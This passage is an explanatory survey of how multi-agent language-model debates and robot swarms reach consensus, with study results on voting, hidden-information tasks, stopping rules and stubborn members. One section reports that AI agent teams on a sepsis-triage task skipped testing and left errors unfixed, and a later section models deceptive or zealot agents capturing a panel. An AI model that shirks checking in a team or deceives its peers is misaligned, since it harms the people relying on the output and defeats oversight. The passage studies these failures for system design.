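These counts make debate look better than it is if agents tend to follow the majority, as the measured adoption curves suggest. Suppose six of the nine reviewers are right, and each agent that updates joins the majority among itself and two random neighbours. Corrections then outnumber new errors by 2.5 to 1, although no agent has checked anything and a vote would have found the same majority. A fairer test compares how often four right agents win over five wrong ones with how often four wrong agents win over five right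 ones. If the right minority succeeds more often, correct answers have an advantage that doesn't depend on how many agents start out holding them.

Debate can also remove the right answer from a panel. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared ten agents that debated with ten that reconsidered their own answers in isolation. In one test of a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, at least one agent was right on 75.0% of questions at the start. This fell to 73.0% after debate but did not change when the agents worked alone. The model changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size without explicit reasoning, so keeping most of its answers limited the loss but did not prevent it.

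### Equal computing budgets

When a debate and a vote use the same number of agents, the debate has an advantage because each extra round uses more computation. Ferreira and colleagues corrected for this by comparing a debate in which three agents each answered three times with a vote over nine separate answers. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
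|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate was clearly better than one agent on the last three tasks, but not better than the vote. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure computation, mostly because the agents read one another's answers. Mixing models did not change the result, as debate scored 1.04 points lower across 80 three-model teams than a vote by the same models.

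Reading peers' messages uses tokens that an agent could use for reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave each agent a fixed number of tokens for both. An agent in a panel of n has about W − k − (n − 1)m tokens left for reasoning, where W is its total, k is the length of the question and m is the length of each peer's message. With 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question and 200-token messages, each agent has 1,400 tokens left in a panel of three and 200 in a panel of nine.

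Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting at 980 combinations of budget and group size, using five open models on four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large. They also cite a study in which debate did better when each agent had a separate budget, so the result depends on how researchers count the budget.

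*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), another comparison at equal compute, found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, but its losses on some questions cancelled most of its wins on others. Debating only the questions where it helps could keep the wins, but the pattern of the first three votes was a poor predictor of which questions those were.

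There is little evidence about the strongest current models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the best ones already answer nearly all of these benchmark questions correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. Stronger models may be better at recognising a sound argument, which would raise q, but they also make fewer errors for debate to correct.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

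So far, every reviewer has had enough information to reach a verdict alone. Suppose a change renames a field in a database. One agent has read the change, and another knows that the billing program still uses the old name. Each fact looks harmless without the other, so both agents answer "safe", as do the other seven, which know neither fact. All nine votes are wrong, and adding voters would not help.

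Reporting probabilities may not help either. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly gives a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. The two reports therefore contain no information about the answer, but the agents could determine it by sharing the names of the connectors.

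In a test with several product features, combining exact probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a program passed on the specifications themselves, the models got all 60 right. Probabilities were enough in another task, where agents had independent sensor readings of the same machine. Similarly, each reading a robot takes of the black and white floor is evidence about the colour by itself, so a swarm can make good decisions by exchanging only opinions.

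Agents must also know which facts to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of service decisions and the other had an error code to look up. With 64 tokens for messages, Qwen models answered all 100 questions when the agent with the code sent it first, compared with 74 when the agent with the table sent as much of it as would fit. A compact encoding removed the difference for tables of up to 64 entries by making the whole table fit.

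Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. All the members know some facts that favour a wrong option, but the facts that reveal the right one are divided among them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, while the bridge to West City and the tunnel to East Town seem open. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

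On three tasks of this kind, Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1.

| Average share choosing the right option | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion was clearly better than a vote here, since almost every GPT-4.1 agent started out wrong. But the groups still missed most of the benefit of having all the facts. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with divided facts reached 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had every fact. The benchmark kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts and usually failed without them. This made some gap before discussion inevitable, but it did not determine how much the agents would recover by talking.

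Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once someone had stated it, but seldom asked what others knew and tended to settle early on the answer that the shared facts suggested. Larger groups did worse. A meta-analysis summarised in *Consilience* (2026) found the same weakness in human groups, which spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member had.

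Current models may not need much encouragement to talk. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave agents running on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a message board without telling them to use it, and reports that agents used it voluntarily. Choosing what to say is harder. A simple structured protocol substantially improved results in Li and colleagues' tests, and the software team could do something similar by having each reviewer list the facts it has found before anyone gives a verdict.

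### When agents leave the checking to others

Swarm models usually treat each member's accuracy as fixed, and a robot takes its readings regardless of how many neighbours it has. But language model agents may check less thoroughly when they are part of a team, a problem psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when it occurs in people.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. It followed up *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found such teams less faithful to their ethical training than single agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions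 asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points for Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team task.

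Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

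Adding conversation or review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system who could change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents for every model.

These teams divided up a job, whereas the nine reviewers all answer the same question, so the effect may be weaker in a panel. But if each agent made less effort because it knew about the other eight, and its accuracy fell from 70% to about 58%, a vote of nine would be no better than one careful agent. In a plain vote, the team can avoid this by not telling the agents about each other. In a debate the agents will find out, so the team should at least collect their first answers before mentioning the others.

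## How fast groups agree and what speed costs

Consensus time is how long a group takes to agree. Swarm engineers usually measure it as the number of minutes until a stated share of the robots, such as 90%, holds the same opinion. For a debate, the natural unit is the round, because each round adds a similar delay and cost.

A group that agrees quickly may agree on the wrong answer, and even a group that agrees on the right one may be unable to change it later. Suppose six of the nine software reviewers say "unsafe", three say "safe", and one randomly chosen reviewer updates at a time. Under the voter model, the panel needs 42 updates on average to become unanimous. Under the majority rule with two random neighbours, it needs only 24, because each reviewer a camp gains makes its next gain more likely. The majority rule is just as fast when the larger camp is wrong. Once the panel is unanimous,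 it cannot change its answer under either rule.

### One hundred robots and two sites

In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) measured how long a real swarm takes to agree. The robots started in a "nest" between two sites, one twice as good as the other, with 50 robots favouring each. Each robot travelled to its favoured site, read the site's quality from a beacon and returned to the nest. There it advertised the site for an average of 8.4 minutes if it was the better site and 4.2 minutes if it was the worse. It then listened to its neighbours' opinions for three seconds, added its own and adopted the majority opinion.

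The experimenters varied how many neighbours a robot could count. With a limit of four, the swarm reached 90% agreement after 66 to 80 minutes (a 95% confidence interval). With a limit of 24, which rarely restricted any robot, it took 55 to 69 minutes. The average group, including the robot itself, had 4.4 members with the limit of four and 8.6 with the limit of 24, a smaller difference than the limits suggest. In all 20 runs a large majority chose the better site. The swarms almost never became unanimous, possibly because some robots had flat batteries or stuck motors.

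The robots therefore showed a difference in speed but none in accuracy. The evidence that faster decisions are less accurate comes from two mathematical models, one for an unlimited swarm and one for exactly 100 robots. Both models matched the experiments once Valentini and colleagues allowed for a delayed start and for the real robots being about three times slower, probably because the robots got in one another's way.

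In the models, a swarm using the majority rule settles on the worse site if too few robots favour the better one at the start. Solving the equations for these two sites gives a tipping point of 33% of the advertising robots in groups of three, 38% in groups of five and 42% in groups of nine, so the better site needs more early support when groups are larger. The gain in speed also shrinks as groups grow. Going from groups of five to nine saves about twice as much time as going from nine to 17.

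In equations for an infinitely large swarm, the better site wins under the weighted voter model from any starting share. With 100 simulated robots, the weighted voter model was generally more accurate than the majority rule when the better site started with less support. Starting from the even split used in the Kilobot experiment, the two rules were equally accurate, and the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast. When the sites were almost equally good, it was up to 20 times as fast. The majority rule therefore suits an evenly divided swarm but is risky when the best option starts with little support.

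### Moderate effort and sparse links

Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, put both rules on one scale. Let x be the share of the votes an agent hears that favour an option, where better options get more votes. The agent adopts the option with probability

P = ½ + ½(2x − 1)^α when x is above one half,

and the curve below one half mirrors this. The number α is the "pooling error", which is larger when agents put less effort into counting votes. At α = 0 an agent always joins the majority, at α = 1 it follows the voter model, and at very high α it tosses a coin.

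Let Q be the quality of the worse option divided by that of the better one. In a large, fully connected group, the better option wins from any mixed start if α lies between Q and 1/Q. Below that range, either option can win, depending on the start. Above it, the group never settles. With Q = 0.9, the reliable range is 0.9 to 1.11. The voter model, in which each member copies one random neighbour, always falls within the reliable range. Copying a neighbour is therefore more reliable than counting everyone and takes only moderate effort, but the group takes longer to agree.

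Reina and colleagues simulated 500 agents on networks where most agents have few links and a small number have many. Groups on sparser networks chose the better option more reliably but took slightly longer. The gain in accuracy was small once every agent had at least three links. On rings, where agents hear only their nearest neighbours, groups with few links were both quick and accurate, so more accurate groups are not always slower.

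Language models' S-shaped adoption curves correspond roughly to values of α below 1. Their debates also have no rule that better options get more advertising, so Q equals 1 unless good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. Under those conditions, the model predicts that a panel will quickly agree on whichever answer leads at the start.

### When a better option appears late

A swarm may also have to change a correct decision when a better option appears. Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, started 50 Kilobots in full agreement on a site of quality 0.6, then introduced a site of quality 0.8. When robots could receive messages only from nearby robots, the swarm moved to the new site in all six runs. When every robot could receive messages from every other, the swarm did not reliably switch. In simulations, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never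 switched to a better site.

Each robot acted on one message, picked at random from those it had received. In a fully connected swarm, a robot that has found the better site competes with every other robot's messages. It also keeps hearing the majority and soon drops its new opinion. With a short communication range, it has fewer competitors and can win over a few neighbours, who then support one another. But an extremely short range slowed the swarm down because robots seldom met, so the swarm adapted fastest with an intermediate number of links.

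The swarm would also leave a poor site for a slightly better one but would leave a good site only for a much better one, although no robot was programmed to behave this way.

A reviewer that runs a failing test after the other eight have settled on "safe" is in a similar position. Suppose the others respond only to the count of opinions, following the steep curve (β = 3) that De Marzo and colleagues measured for some models. In a full debate, each sees "unsafe" from one of its eight peers and switches with a probability of about 1%, so the expected number of switches after one round is 0.09. In a ring, each of the reviewer's two neighbours sees "unsafe" from one of its two peers and switches with a probability of 50%, so the expected number is one. If the reviewers read the test result and understand it, the number of links matters much less.

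Unlike a swarm, the software team can also have its program delete the discussion and give the failing test to a new panel, whose members have no earlier agreement to overcome.

### When waiting brings in evidence

Robots gather evidence over time. The Kilobots began with arbitrary opinions and advertised both sites as excellent until they had visited them, so an early majority could be due to chance alone. Language model agents usually evaluate the question before they send a message, so a vote on their first answers loses evidence only if they could still collect or exchange more.

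Suppose each of the nine reviewers runs one new test per round and sides with the majority of its own results. If each result points to the right verdict 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of the nine is right 73% of the time after one round, 82% after three and 88% after five. Stopping after the first round instead of the fifth therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the reviewers only reread the same description in each round, stopping early gives up no new test results.

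When the evidence is divided among agents, the number of rounds they need depends on how much each can share at a time. In an experiment by Mansuri and colleagues, agents that held private documents could place one per round on a board that everyone could read, so an agent with three relevant documents needed three rounds to share them. Agents can also need more rounds when one fact determines where to find the next. Chu and Shen point to a classic problem called pointer chasing, in which an entry in one agent's table gives a location in the other's table, the entry there gives a location in the first, and so on. If the tables are too long to send whole, each step may need another message.

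Extra rounds should therefore help most when agents gather evidence between rounds, hold different facts, or can check a proposed answer more easily than they can find one. They should help little on exam questions where all the agents start with the same information and similar knowledge.

### More rounds or more agents

Tests on exam questions mostly fit this prediction. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) compared a single vote with a five-round debate, with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the vote scored 94.4% and the debate 93.8%. On school mathematics, both scored 99.0%. The debate made five times as many calls to the models and took more than four times as long. Each test had about 200 questions and the scores were close to the maximum, so the comparison could not detect a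 difference of a few points.

Weaker models have more room to improve, but extra rounds did not reliably help them either. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as rounds increased, and on competition mathematics it fell slightly after the first few. *L-MAD* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on legal reasoning with up to five rounds of debate, and accuracy declined gradually as debates grew longer. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models discussing cultural norms did best, at 79.7%, after a single exchange, and one of them sometimes fell into loops in longer debates. Choi and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed flat or fell from round to round.

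Adding agents helped more often than adding rounds. In *M3MAD-Bench*, going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics and from 66.6% to 70.2% on mathematical questions about images. *L-MAD* also found a modest gain from more agents. A new agent adds a fresh attempt at the question, while a new round mostly reworks existing attempts. However, one mathematics model in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) got worse as the number of agents grew. A plain vote can also use the extra agents' attempts, so better scores from larger debates do not show that the discussion helped.

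Discussion does help on some tasks. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), agents turned written problems into mathematical optimisation models, and one round of debate raised accuracy on a set of complex problems from 54.1% to 79.3%. Accuracy on a set of industrial problems kept rising through the third round, but extra rounds could lower it on simpler sets. Debate may have worked so well here because agents can compare a proposed model with the written problem line by line.

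Results on graduate-level science questions fit the prediction less well. In a trial with 50 such questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the majority answer of three agents became more accurate up to about the fourth round and then levelled off. All the agents saw the same question, so new evidence cannot explain the rise. They may have recognised sound reasoning when they read it. The trial was small, and it was run to choose the number of rounds, not to compare debate with a vote that used the same amount of computation.

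In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 24.3% of debates ended after one round. Going by the reported shares, about 90% of these reached the right answer, compared with about 45% of the longer debates, though the longer ones still produced 61% of all correct answers. The difference in accuracy arises partly because agents that agree at once have usually received an easier question, so it does not show that stopping the longer debates early would have helped.

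### Sparse debates

Language model debates can also do well with fewer links between agents. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) cites experiments in which agents that read only some of their peers matched or beat a full debate at lower cost. It also cites work in which moderately sparse networks limited the spread of errors but still passed on useful information. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025), accuracy levelled off at six communication links and fell with more than seven, probably because the agents had too much to read.

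This resembles the result for robots, but the cause may be different. Talamali's robots acted on one message at a time, so an extra neighbour made each message less likely to influence the robot. A language model agent normally reads every message, so an extra neighbour makes its prompt longer. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that changing the links also changes the amount of communication unless researchers hold it fixed. A sparse debate may therefore do better because its prompts are shorter rather than because its agents resist a mistaken majority. When Dhayalkar's agents read one neighbour at a time, which kept the prompts equally short, the shape of the network had little effect on the outcome.

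These debate experiments also used questions whose answers did not change, so they tested accuracy but not the ability to adapt, which Talamali and colleagues found to be the main benefit of sparse links.

Sparse links slow the spread of information when agents hold different facts. In a ring of nine, a fact takes four rounds to reach every agent, while in a full debate it takes one. Talamali and colleagues likewise found that information spread fastest through fully connected swarms when robots only passed it on and did not vote. The software team could therefore send every test result to all nine reviewers but show each reviewer only a few of the others' verdicts. This would spread the evidence quickly without exposing everyone to the same early majority. These studies did not separate facts from verdicts in this way, so the design is worth testing.

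### How a group knows when to stop

A robot cannot directly observe whether the swarm has agreed. Under a quorum rule, it estimates support for its option from the neighbours it meets. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the robot acts on the decision, for example by moving to the chosen site.

A higher quorum threshold makes premature action less likely but slows the decision. Suppose 60% of a large swarm favours one site and a robot samples five neighbours. At least four of them will favour that site 34% of the time, so a quorum of four would often be met too soon. Requiring all five cuts this to 8%, but even when 90% of the swarm favours the site, a robot would meet that quorum in only 59% of samples. Valentini and colleagues describe a related rule, the k-unanimity rule, under which a robot switches to an option only after meeting k supporters of it in a row. Larger values of k make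 decisions slower but more accurate.

Robots that are away exploring complicate the estimate. With the times from the Kilobot experiment, the model implies that 58% of the robots would be in the nest advertising once the swarm agreed on the better site, but only 41% once it agreed on the worse one. A designer who sets a quorum as a number of advertisers has to allow for this difference.

A program that runs a debate has access to every answer and can count them exactly. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* compares stopping at the first majority, at unanimity, and when entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, falls below a threshold. *HCP-MAD* also stops its two-agent debates if both agents keep their conflicting answers or repeatedly swap them. *SMADE-IE* (2026) stops when one answer has a clear lead or when the estimated probabilities barely change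 between rounds.

When a group's answers stop changing, it makes sense to end the discussion, because another round will probably produce the same result, but the lack of change is a poor reason to trust the answer. In Valentini and colleagues' equations for the majority rule, agreement is stable whether the group has settled on the better site or the worse one, and a few dissenters cannot overturn it. This stability comes from the update rule and would exist even if no robot had measured anything.

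### Unanimous and wrong

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often models agree on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated 4,158 ten-option questions in eight subjects. When debates stopped at unanimity, most ended within two rounds. Unanimous answers reached before the final round were right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% in law.

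The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 23.9% of these they ended up unanimous on a wrong answer. On the 2,195 questions where they agreed from the start, they were unanimously wrong about 5% of the time. Agreement after a dispute is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among separate first answers. Disputed questions are harder, which explains some of the difference, but a program that records only the final tally cannot distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

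To decide which unanimous answers to accept, Wang and colleagues asked each agent for a probability for every option and averaged the results. They then used questions with known answers to set a cutoff so that the options above it include the right one about 95% of the time. If only one option is above the cutoff, the system acts on it. Otherwise it sends the question to a person.

At the final round, this check flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Of all unanimous answers, 14.6% were wrong. Accepting only the unflagged ones would lower the error rate to about 4%, but people would have to review the rest, nearly 40% of the unanimous answers. A simpler rule, which required an average probability of at least 95% for the top option, did about as well. In law, where the agents were least reliable, the cutoff let the system settle only 6.2% of questions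 without a person.

Morandi used past debates to try to learn when agreement is informative. After each round, a judge model scored how closely the agents' answers matched, from 0 to 1. The program then calculated the ratio between how likely that score was in past debates that ended correctly and how likely it was in those that ended wrongly. It multiplied these ratios from round to round and stopped when the evidence was strong enough either way. This procedure is called a sequential probability ratio test.

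On school mathematics, the average agreement score was 0.85 in debates that ended correctly and 0.38 in those that ended wrongly. The adaptive debate nearly always stopped after one round, with an accuracy of 97.0%. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, so the agents agreed just as closely when they were wrong. There the debate ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of the questions and used about twice as much computation as the five-round debate. The estimates came from 40 questions per subject set, and with models this accurate, very few of those debates can have ended wrongly. On both sets, a plain vote used less computation than the adaptive debate and was at least as accurate.

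Stopping a debate at the right time works better when combined with a good way of choosing the answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to do both. With Llama 3.1 8B agents on MMLU, accuracy was 67.2% when the model did both, 62.4% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote picked the answer, and 63.6% when it only picked the answer after three fixed rounds.

The software team learns most from agreement it records before the reviewers discuss a change. If all nine separately call the change safe, a debate adds little unless someone has new evidence. If they become unanimous only after arguing, the team should check what changed their minds. It has reason to accept the verdict if they were persuaded by a test result that anyone can rerun, but if they switched because more of the others agreed, it has reason to send the change to a person.

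## What stubborn or deceptive members do to a group

So far, every reviewer on the software team has tried to give the right answer. Now suppose one of the nine is a zealot that calls every change "safe", whatever it reads. It may be malicious or broken, or a designer may have put it there on purpose.

A Byzantine agent is more general, because it may behave in any way, such as changing its story from round to round or supporting whichever side is losing. A persuasive deceiver sticks to one wrong answer, as a zealot does, but adapts its arguments to the objections it hears. Adapting arguments makes no difference among robots that exchange only opinions, but it could matter a great deal in a debate. Verdicts alone cannot distinguish a zealot from an honest reviewer that has found a real fault and refuses to give way.

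Stubborn or deceptive members can make a group adopt the wrong answer (capture) or prevent it from adopting any answer (deadlock). Deadlock is easier to handle because the team running the group can see it and refer the decision to a person, whereas a captured group looks like one that has worked correctly.

### What a zealot costs a vote

In a plain vote, no agent sees the zealot's answer, so the zealot affects only its own vote. If a change is unsafe and one of the nine agents always answers "safe", at least five of the other eight must be right for the panel to reject it. With independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, accuracy falls as follows.

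| Zealots for "safe" among nine agents | Vote right on unsafe changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 1 | 80.6% |
| 2 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16.8% |

When a change is safe, the zealot's vote is correct, and a single zealot raises the panel's accuracy to 94.2%. A very large panel can outvote its zealots as long as they make up less than 28.6% of it, because the 70% of honest members who vote correctly still outnumber everyone else. If the honest members were 90% accurate, the limit would be 44%.

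A majority vote among nine members choosing between two answers always produces a winner, so zealots cannot deadlock this panel. If the team required unanimity, a single zealot could deadlock it by blocking every "unsafe" verdict.

### Zealots among agents that copy

Under the voter model a zealot's influence grows with time. Let a be the share of the group that are zealots for "safe", b the share that are zealots for "unsafe", and x the long-run average share of the whole group that holds "safe". The remaining members copy random neighbours, so each of them holds "safe" with probability x. Therefore

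x = a + (1 − a − b)x, which gives x = a / (a + b).

In the long run, the share of the group that holds an opinion equals the share of zealots who hold it. The number of ordinary members and their starting opinions do not affect this share.

A single zealot with no opposing zealot therefore brings the whole group to its answer eventually. If the other eight reviewers all start with "unsafe" and update one at a time, this takes 98 updates on average, or about twelve each. Most debates end long before that, but accuracy starts falling in the first round. When all eight copy a random neighbour at the same time, each has a one-in-eight chance of copying the zealot, so every round multiplies their expected accuracy on unsafe changes by 7/8. It falls from 70% to 61% after one round and 47% after three.

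Two opposed zealots keep a group from reaching lasting agreement. With one on each side and seven ordinary reviewers between them, every split of the seven is equally likely in the long run, from all "safe" to all "unsafe". The panel can be almost unanimous for "safe" at one point and almost unanimous for "unsafe" later. In a large swarm with many zealots on both sides, a on one side and b on the other, the share of members who agree with the first side stays close to a / (a + b).

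The majority rule gives an existing agreement some protection, because an ordinary member seldom samples two zealots at once. Suppose a large group has agreed on the right option, and each ordinary member adopts the majority opinion among itself and two random neighbours. If all the zealots favour the wrong option, they overturn the agreement only if they make up more than about 17% of the group (exactly 3 − 2√2). The same threshold applies when the group has agreed on the wrong option and all the zealots favour the right one.

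### How much a better option helps

In the weighted voter model, members copy the better option q times as readily as the worse one. Suppose a share z of the group are zealots for the worse option, there are no zealots for the better one, and a share x of the group holds the worse option. An ordinary member then adopts the better option with probability q(1 − x) / (x + q(1 − x)). In the long run, the share holding the better option must equal the share of ordinary members multiplied by this probability:

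1 − x = (1 − z) · q(1 − x) / (x + q(1 − x)).

One solution is x = 1, which is capture. Dividing both sides by 1 − x gives the other, x = qz / (q − 1). This is below 1 only if

z < 1 − 1/q.

The better option therefore survives at q = 2 if zealots make up less than half of the group, but at q = 1.05 only if they make up less than 4.8%.

The better option can survive without holding a majority. At q = 2, a group with 25% zealots splits evenly, and with 40% zealots only a fifth of the group holds the better option. The better option keeps a majority only if the share of zealots, z, is below half of the threshold.

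The formula assumes a large group in which anyone can meet anyone and every ordinary member recognises the better option equally well, and it ignores chance. For a panel of nine with one zealot and q = 2, it predicts that support for the wrong answer will settle at 22%. But chance copying will eventually bring the whole panel to the wrong answer, though this takes about 830 updates on average instead of 98.

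Simulations agree with the formula where they can be compared. Prasetyo, De Masi and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of differential quality and differential zealotry in the best-of-n problem*, simulated swarms of 100 and 1,000 robots under this rule. In one case, one site was twice as good as the other, and 25% of the robots were zealots for the worse site and 5% for the better. A swarm of 100 split almost evenly. Adding the 5% to the formula gives the worse site 46%. The general pattern was the same at both swarm sizes, so the outcome in large swarms depends on the zealots' share.

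In the equation, adding zealots only for the better site always helps that site. Prasetyo and colleagues also suggest that these zealots can leave a swarm more exposed to zealots for the worse site, but their comparison held the ratio between the two kinds of zealots fixed, so each extra zealot for the better site came with up to ten for the worse.

### How many informed robots offset a zealot

Some robots may be unable to measure a site's quality, for example because of a poor sensor. *Robot swarm democracy* (De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues, 2021) simulated 1,000 robots of three types. Informed robots advertised a site for a time proportional to its quality. Uninformed robots advertised every site for the same time. Zealots never changed the site they favored. The better site was up to twice as good as the worse one. Its zealots always made up 1.25% of the swarm, while the worse site's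 zealots made up between 0% and 50%.

When all the ordinary robots were uninformed and followed the voter model, the worse site took over once it had slightly more zealots than the better site, even if the better site was twice as good. This matches the voter formula, which gives the worse site 80% of the swarm with 5% zealots against 1.25%. When all the ordinary robots were informed, the worse site needed more zealots to take over as the quality of the better site increased.

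The simplified weighted model gives the number of informed robots needed to offset each zealot. Uninformed robots pass on opinions in the proportions they hear them, so they favour neither side, and the balance equation reduces to z = (q − 1)w, where w is the share of the group that is informed and holds the worse option. Since w cannot exceed the total share of informed robots, the better option survives only if there are more informed robots than the number of zealots divided by q − 1. It therefore needs just over one informed robot per zealot at q = 2, just over five at q = 1.2 and just over twenty at q = 1.05.

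De Masi and colleagues examined mixtures of informed and uninformed robots most closely under the majority rule, and the pattern was similar. With 5% zealots, a large enough proportion of informed robots brought the swarm to the better site if that site was at least 1.2 times as good as the other. With 10%, the better site had to be at least 1.4 times as good. With 20%, informed robots made much less difference.

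When zealots were few, the majority rule also had two possible outcomes, with some evenly divided swarms settling on the better site and others on the worse. De Masi and colleagues therefore consider the voter model more robust, since under it a much better site could still win against about 25% zealots. Their swarms started evenly divided, so this finding is consistent with the majority rule protecting an existing agreement. Their summary that swarms go wrong above about 10% zealots is a rule of thumb, and both their results and the formula allow for more zealots when the sites differ greatly.

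Experiments with 20 and 40 Kilobots broadly matched the simulations. Each condition had only five runs, too few to show the majority rule's two outcomes separately.

Zealots can also be useful. De Masi and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which each site had the same small number of zealots. The zealots kept both sites advertised, so the swarm could switch if the sites' qualities changed. Without zealots, a swarm that had agreed on a site stayed with it.

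### Overturning a convention among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested how zealots affect a convention, a choice that matters only because others make it too. Random pairs of agents each picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its last few encounters. Once the whole group used one letter, the experimenters introduced zealots that always used the other.

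Groups with no history tended to settle on one letter of the pair, and for most models this preferred letter was harder to dislodge.

| Model | Group size | Zealots needed to overturn the preferred letter | Zealots needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

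The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter without any zealots. At the other extreme, 67% is no longer a minority.

With fewer zealots than this, the groups settled into a mixture of the two letters. The voter model predicts that even one unopposed zealot eventually wins, so these thresholds seem closer to what the majority rule predicts. For most of the language models, though, a group counted as overturned only if it switched within 30 rounds, so the experiment would have missed slower switches.

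A zealot's position in the network also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents playing a version of this game on networks where a few agents had many links. The agents followed responses that Flint and colleagues had previously extracted from four language models for every possible memory. Zealots needed to make up a median of 3% of the population in the best-connected positions, 16% when placed at random and 35% in the least connected positions.

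Conventions were often easier to overturn in sparse networks. Zealots placed at random overturned GPT-4o's preferred convention with 12% of the population when each agent had four neighbours, compared with 17% when anyone could meet anyone. For Llama 3.1, the sparse network required more zealots, 31% compared with 24%. Sparse links let Talamali's Kilobots adopt a better site that appeared late, because a few robots could support one another against the majority. Sparse links can help a few zealots in the same way, whether or not they are right.

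### Agents with a reason to resist

No letter was the right answer, and agents earned points only for matching, so an agent that switches once enough of its partners use the other letter is playing the game well. A reviewer that has seen a test fail, however, has evidence for its answer that doesn't depend on the others.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how much a model's own leaning counts. They extended the S-shaped adoption curve to

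P = ½(tanh(β(m + h)) + 1),

where β is again the majority force, m is an opinion's lead among the agents, and h is the model's own bias towards that opinion. A bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of 20 percentage points. The curve fitted nearly all combinations of nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions.

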